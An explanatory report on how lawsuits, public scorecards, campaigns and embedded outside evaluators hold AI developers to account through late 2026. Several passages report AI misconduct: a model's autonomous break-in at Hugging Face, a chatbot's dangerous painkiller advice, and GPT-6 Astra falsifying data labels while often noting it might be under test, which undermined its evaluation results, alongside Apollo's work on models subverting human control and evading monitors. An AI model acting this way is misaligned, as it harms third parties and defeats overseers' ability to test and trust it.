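Many cases settle before trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling encouraged other families, but in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several of them without disclosing the terms. Settling gives a family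 certainty and spares it from reliving a death in court, but it also means there is no public trial, and anyone else with a similar claim may have to gather the same evidence again.

The FTC publishes its settlement orders and normally invites comments on them. A private settlement could also include an outside auditor, but a lawyer for a family suing the developer is mainly responsible for winning compensation for the family, and the family may be the only one outside the company able to enforce the promise.

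### Who can sue, and where

A researcher who finds the painkiller flaw usually can't sue over it. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could seek damages for the false label. By the same reasoning, someone who ignored the painkiller advice probably couldn't seek damages in federal court, but someone whose liver it damaged could.

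State courts set their own rules on who can sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't need to show a loss. Attorney General Rob Bonta could therefore sue under this law over the Hugging Face break-in, while someone who was only alarmed by it could not.

Even an injured user may be unable to sue in court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days, and they bar users from suing as a group. An arbitrator can order a company to produce documents, but hearings are private, discovery is usually narrower than in court, and one arbitrator's decision doesn't bind the next. It is unclear whether a child can agree to such terms. One mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family's claim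 into arbitration because of terms her son accepted at 15.

Arbitration clauses don't bind the government, which never agreed to them, and they should rarely bind a victim such as Adams whose claim doesn't depend on the contract. This gives state lawsuits an advantage over private ones.

All these routes are slow. The New York Times waited more than two years for the ruling that upheld its access to the logs, and by then OpenAI had replaced the models that produced many of them. A court can punish a company for what an old model did, but an order that names specific tests or filters may be out of date before anyone enforces it. An order that requires regular outside assessments stays useful longer, because the assessor can change the tests when the models change.

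### Changes made while being sued

Companies often change their products long before a judge rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta was "encouraged" by the company's response to the case. By the time Florida sued, OpenAI also had a tool that estimates users' ages and a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

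Character.AI went further and announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It was then facing Garcia's suit, the FTC's inquiry and a new Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors. The company said it had acted after news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. That is some evidence that official pressure mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lawsuit.

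The order of events can rule out a cause. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) describes changes that OpenAI announced in August, including better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. California announced its investigation in September and sued in November, so its suit didn't cause those changes. The break-in itself might have been enough to prompt them. A coalition of 15 other states, led by Iowa, had also begun pressing OpenAI for information in August, and Florida's suit was already under way.

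None of these changes gave outsiders a new right to check whether they worked. A parent can switch on the controls, but only OpenAI knows how often its age estimates are wrong across all its users.

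## Does public pressure change what developers do?

Companies often change something under public pressure, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they would have made the change anyway. The best measurements come from software that analyzes faces, an older kind of AI product.

### What happened when researchers named companies

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They sent each system's API photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About a fifth were darker-skinned women, who were scarce in earlier test sets. The systems mislabeled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

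The researchers sent the companies a draft that did not name them in December 2017, then named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the draft, and the other two companies took about six months. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. They published the comparison in 2019.

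| Company | Named in 2018? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

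Chance can't explain the improvement, because each test included about 270 darker-skinned women. The companies also couldn't have trained their software on the photographs, because the researchers had kept them private. But the paper described the set well enough for a company to build a similar one. IBM built one and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate of 17%.

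The comparison supports the idea that naming companies pushes them to improve. All three named companies improved most for the group that the study had highlighted, and both unnamed companies did worse in 2018 than any of the named ones. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also picked Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the original study, so the two weren't a random sample. With only five companies, one unusual firm could change the result.

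Amazon's later behavior is further evidence. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon released an update after the 2019 comparison named it, and that its software then had smaller gaps between groups in labeling gender than in other tasks. The same was true of Microsoft. *Saving Face* warns that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. Police mostly use face recognition to match a suspect's photograph, not to label gender. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, some produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

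### Grading companies in public

Researchers and campaigners now regularly publish scores comparing named AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues included questions about whether a company runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, explains how outsiders can report them, and discloses its policy on suing good-faith testers. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then object or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

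The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, which is good evidence that an index can get companies to disclose information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that developers, writing their own reports for the first time, each disclosed new information on about 16 indicators. But most of the gain disappeared in 2025. Half as many companies wrote reports, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35.

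Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025. Rankings are therefore somewhat more reliable than changes in score, since every company faces the same questions in a given year. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged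 the grades.

In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In the first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic led with a C and Meta failed, according to a forum post, *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F.

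Small differences in these scores mean little. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, but if all seven experts graded every area, one expert could move a company's overall score by about 0.02 by raising one grade a full letter.

A company can raise its score on either index by publishing more, without making its product safer. For example, a developer that published a test showing that its chatbot gave dangerous painkiller advice could earn a transparency point that a competitor with a safer chatbot but no published test would miss. This is a weak objection to the transparency index, which is meant to measure only disclosure. Regulators, journalists and customers can also act on what companies disclose.

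The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a limited measure of safety. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Benchmarks of how models behave are a small part of the total. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

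### Google's late safety report

Campaigners can also hold a company to a specific promise. In May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in those assessments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It explained the delay by calling the model experimental, although the public could already use it. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the omission, and Google published a short report in mid-April. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but didn't say who they were or whether any worked for a government.

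PauseAI's British members then emailed their members of parliament. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories, who included former defense secretary Des Browne (TIME), asked for a timetable for future safety reports and clearer commitments on government testing (MLex, 2025, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*).

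Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it also confirmed that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it, so these government testers had no chance to find a problem before the public got access.

Google did better with its next major model. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a model card the same day, said it had given the UK institute early access, and named several outside assessors, including Apollo Research. The letter may have helped, but Google had other reasons to change. That summer it had signed the European Code of Practice, which requires outside evaluation, and in September California had passed SB 53, which requires a report on each new model.

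### Investors, customers and insurers

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions for a vote. In February 2024, Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade-union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal lost with 37.5% of the vote, which is a lot for a resolution that management opposed. Boards can usually ignore even the resolutions that pass. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them most of the votes, so other investors can't pass a resolution the founders oppose, though the vote can still embarrass them.

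Anthropic's planned share listing creates duties that it didn't have as a private company. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a document that contains its audited accounts and describes its main risks and significant lawsuits. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a seriously misleading statement in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Once listed, the company must report every quarter and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important.

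These rules protect investors, so they make companies disclose more about money than about safety. A company can warn that its models "may cause harm" without saying how often they do. The painkiller flaw would probably stay out of the filings unless it led to expensive lawsuits. The rule on cybersecurity incidents covers damage to the company's own systems and data, so it might not apply if the company's model broke into someone else's.

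Large customers have more direct influence because they can ask questions before they sign a contract. The three most transparent companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only four companies, and the fourth, Amazon, scored only 39.

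A customer can also push for fewer safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

Insurers could require an audit before covering an AI company, much as they require sprinklers before covering a warehouse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines audits with insurance for AI agents. Larger insurers have been more reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A small company without insurance may struggle to win customers, but the largest developers can pay many claims themselves.

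### Why the pressure fades

Companies can take back their promises once public attention moves on. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Some now say they would pause only if competitors did too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

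The companies have an argument for retreating, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the retreat also shows a weakness of scorecards, which work partly by making a company look worse than its competitors. When the four highest-ranked companies all weaken the same promise, none looks much worse than the others, and Anthropic could still rank first.

Companies under pressure also tend to choose the easiest concession that will end the press coverage. After the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could add a few words about unnamed testers in an afternoon. Giving a government institute several weeks with an unreleased model might have delayed the launch. A campaign that asks for "more transparency" lets the company choose either response, so it helps to ask for specifics, such as the testers' names and the dates on which they got access.

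Little-known firms have less to fear from bad publicity. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives bad advice, its users will blame the pharmacy and may never learn whose model it runs on. Any pressure on the developer then has to come from the pharmacy, as its customer. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are less familiar to most Western consumers than OpenAI or Google, didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey. But xAI, which is well known as Elon Musk's company, didn't answer either, though it had answered the previous survey. And Face++, though little known in the West, cut its errors on darker-skinned women more than Microsoft or IBM did, perhaps because the businesses that bought its software could easily switch.

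### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Campaigners can also face legal pressure for their work. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its move away from its nonprofit origins. That August it subpoenaed Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had lobbied for SB 53. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that there were two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them to Calvin's home at dinnertime.

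In October, after SB 53 became law, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI had asked for documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and for any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report that Calvin said no such documents existed. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI also wanted everything Encode had on SB 53 and how the law might affect OpenAI.

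Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena. The Decoder reports that it demanded the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded the group, the answer would have been no. According to the news summary service Particle News, at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas, and six of them had no part in Musk's lawsuit.

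OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and several groups had begun criticizing OpenAI's restructuring after Musk challenged it. Kwon said the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 but only suggested ways to align it with other rules.

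OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who was behind Encode's brief, since Musk owned a competitor and courts often allow questions about a group's interest in a case. But that reason doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted Encode's documents on a state safety bill, and it is a weak basis for demanding so much from groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. Some of its employees publicly questioned the tactic.

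The subpoenas caused problems for Encode and The Midas Project, whatever OpenAI intended. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the subpoena. A group that can't get insurance or free lawyers may decide to criticize a different company.

### Pledges, published policies and changed practice

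Campaigners often announce a victory when a company makes a pledge. Critics can quote a pledge, but the company can usually reinterpret or drop it with few consequences. The Seoul commitments were pledges, as were the promises to pause and to admit outside evaluators that developers made in September 2026. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 were also asking for pledges.

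A published policy is harder to abandon quietly, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. It may also have legal force, as safety frameworks now do in California, but a company can fully comply with a policy that requires little.

Outsiders can check some changes in what a developer does more easily than others. They can see whether Google publishes a safety report on launch day, but not whether its managers would delay a launch because of what the testers found.

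In the painkiller case, a developer might pledge to take medical safety seriously and publish a rule that its chatbot must give only the dose on the label, but the chatbot might still give the dangerous advice to one in ten people who mention alcohol. The researcher could check by asking the original 500 questions again, along with new ones the developer has never seen. Raji and Buolamwini could measure a change in practice because they had error rates from before the publicity and had kept the photographs private. Nobody has similar figures on how carefully Google tested its models before and after the parliamentarians' letter.

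## What access did developers grant outside evaluators in late 2026?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside developers' offices, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR close to that level of access. A month later, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations, one of which says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

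### The September promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the idea within about 30 hours, judging by the times encoded in the ID numbers of their X posts. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reuters quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as saying that they should have "editorial independence".

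Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed a White House accord that month. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Microsoft isn't among the six, although Nadella had backed embedding.

The accord gave no dates, but Stan reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in December with the government's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is supposed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. A company could meet the December audit requirement by hiring an auditor, even if it showed the auditor very little.

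More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations tried to pin the promises down in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades study. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. No developer may own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay can't depend on what they find. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
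- Each developer should bring in several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should let them speak directly to the board and publish their evidence. Redactions should protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and the process should have a time limit.
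- Developers can't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators need to know that their funding will continue even then.
- Evaluators should get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk work, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

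Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, know better than most people what an evaluator needs, but they worked for organizations that stood to get this work. The signatories' exception for intellectual property is also large, since a developer could claim that almost anything about how it trains a model is a trade secret.

### Anthropic's choice of evaluators

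On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

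Accenture probably fails the letter's test of independence. Anthropic is paying it, according to The Next Web, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. An evaluator whose colleagues sell services built on a model has a reason not to find much wrong with it. Anthropic's own test is looser: evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could pass.

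METR fits the letter's conditions much better. It has traditionally refused payment for its evaluations, though its website says companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools. They have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

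Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Evaluators with broad access to a company may still not know which of its internal dashboards to check.

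### Who decides what the evaluators publish?

Two days before Anthropic's announcement about METR, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to the sources' timeline in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, more than three weeks after the promises of editorial freedom. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

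Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misread a test result, but Anthropic could correct errors by commenting on a draft, without having the power to block it. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

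Reuters reports that the talks also covered a ban on evaluators working inside two companies at the same time, to keep secrets from reaching rivals. Such a rule would make it harder to compare companies, and there are few qualified evaluators.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, argues in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists form their own view and helps readers tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. It also helps rival companies learn which safety measures work, because they find out about each other's methods mainly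 through public documents.

That last benefit resembles the harm developers fear. Cotra wants companies to copy each other's safety practices, while Anthropic wants to keep rivals from copying whatever makes its research faster. The same evidence can help with both kinds of copying. For example, a safety researcher can use a chart of how quickly a model improves in training to estimate how soon it could become dangerous, and a competitor can use it to judge how well the training method works.

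### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own program in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. Tests of OpenAI's monitoring systems are also in scope.
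- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire is the hardest to call an outside evaluator. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day sell to them.

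The table sets the letter's conditions beside the arrangements with the clearest published terms:

| | The letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Doesn't say | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays? | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on findings | No fee, by METR's usual practice; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Fee unclear; OpenAI provides tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
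| What can it see? | Whatever senior risk staff can | Nearly what Anthropic's risk team can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| For how long? | Doesn't say | From October 2026, end date unclear | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Who sets the questions? | Evaluators choose their methods | METR chooses its methods, by Anthropic's account | Four claims set out in advance | Limited to OpenAI's alignment tests |
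| What can the company redact? | Intellectual property, private data, and security or safety risks | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator say so? | Yes | Yes, and whether its findings depended on the missing material | Yes, and how the cuts affect its conclusions | Yes, if the limits meaningfully affected its conclusions |

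The developer chose the evaluator in all three cases. The letter doesn't forbid this, but a company can then pick the organization it finds easiest to work with. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" also goes further than the letter allows, even though its evaluators see the most. An evaluator with wide access gathers more non-public information, so a developer with a broad right to redact can remove more of the report.

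Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish the results. The other two columns have no such restriction. It leaves a serious gap, because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can stop a release. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee and will report publicly which extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

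### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

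These are all claims that a danger is absent or would be detected, so finding no problem is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work is therefore valuable. If OpenAI provided only the logs from its coding tools, for example, Apollo could say that it hadn't checked how models behaved elsewhere in the company. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

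The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team stopped running a safety test because a new model kept failing it, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo could also check the test records and publish what it found, subject to redaction. But if OpenAI declined to confirm the claim and the records were inconclusive, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, without telling readers about the canceled test.

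OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting this rule, because an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story. A formal confirmation is also more useful to readers than an anonymous remark, since the company has to stand behind it. But the most revealing conversations are often about things nobody wrote down, such as a manager's offhand instruction to ship on Friday regardless of the test results. If two employees who heard the instruction told a journalist, the journalist could print it without OpenAI's permission, but Apollo probably couldn't, however many employees told it the same thing.

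OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee who wants to complain about a manager will probably keep quiet under those conditions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Asking for other employees helps only if Apollo has heard of the person with the important information.

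### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Few people claim that the assessors' access matched an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the access was very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an "employee" with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Transluce also calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's.

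Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He adds that OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The program plausibly meets the accord, which commits OpenAI only to outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI may be starting with the easier promise, but its announcement would read much the same if it wanted to drop Altman's harder one without saying so. Mowshowitz still welcomes the arrangements because the evaluators are credible, the questions matter, and OpenAI chose to ask them voluntarily.

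OpenAI's main defense is that this is a first phase. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A cautious start makes sense when outsiders are working with unreleased models, since a leak could do real damage. But Anthropic faced the same risk and lack of standards, and it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI may also be more careful about evaluators' conversations with staff because ten states are suing it, and their lawyers could try to obtain whatever employees told an evaluator.

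The evaluators accepted partly because their usual access was so poor. When Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release, it had a nearly finished version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* records that Astra mentioned it might be in a test in 41 to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo should learn more from four months with the training records than from another three days with a finished model that may recognize the tests.

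In late September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that tests just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures could happen while only the company's own staff are using a model. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider with a login to the finished product can't see. Apollo called for access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted considerably less.

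Transluce calls its six weeks a "first step" and intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, though the details aren't settled. Working in stages is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives OpenAI some leverage, because an evaluator hoping for better access in the spring has a reason not to embarrass the company in January. The letter asked for protection against retaliation, but a developer could easily retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back, and that would be hard to prove.

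Evaluators can refuse poor terms. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though it had examined the model. The public can learn something from a refusal if the evaluator is free to announce it, but the company's own tests remain the main evidence on the model.

### What the evaluators have published so far

METR published the first results of its new access at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the access. The main result was a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.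 That METR could say so publicly shows it has some editorial freedom, whatever evidence Anthropic redacts.

An earlier METR review, published on 20 October, was done under older terms and drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The November review was heavily redacted despite its more generous contract, probably because its team had seen far more that was worth hiding. Formal publication rights are therefore a poor guide to how much evidence will reach the public.

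The OpenAI program has had little time to produce anything. As of 3 December, Apollo's publication list included no report from the program. Transluce was due to start that month, so its six weeks should end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will probably run until at least March.

### Why did developers agree to this?

Developers had started opening up to outside evaluators before the Hugging Face break-in in July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The break-in may explain why companies that had already shared their models began offering evaluators desks in their offices. NPR says that Altman's promise came after details of the attack had shaken the field, and the incident gave evaluators a concrete example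 of what they had been missing.

Competition best explains the speed of the September promises. Four company heads are unlikely to have reached the same conclusion independently within 30 hours of Amodei's post. Once one developer had offered access to outsiders, rivals that didn't would have looked as if they had something to hide. Competition doesn't explain why Amodei went first, and it puts more pressure on companies to match a promise than to match the access that follows.

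Pending legislation probably mattered less, because the FRONTIER Act was still in committee when the companies made their promises. The bill would give auditors the right to access staff and systems, which gives a company some reason to set up its own program early, in the hope of influencing the rules or arguing that they are unnecessary.

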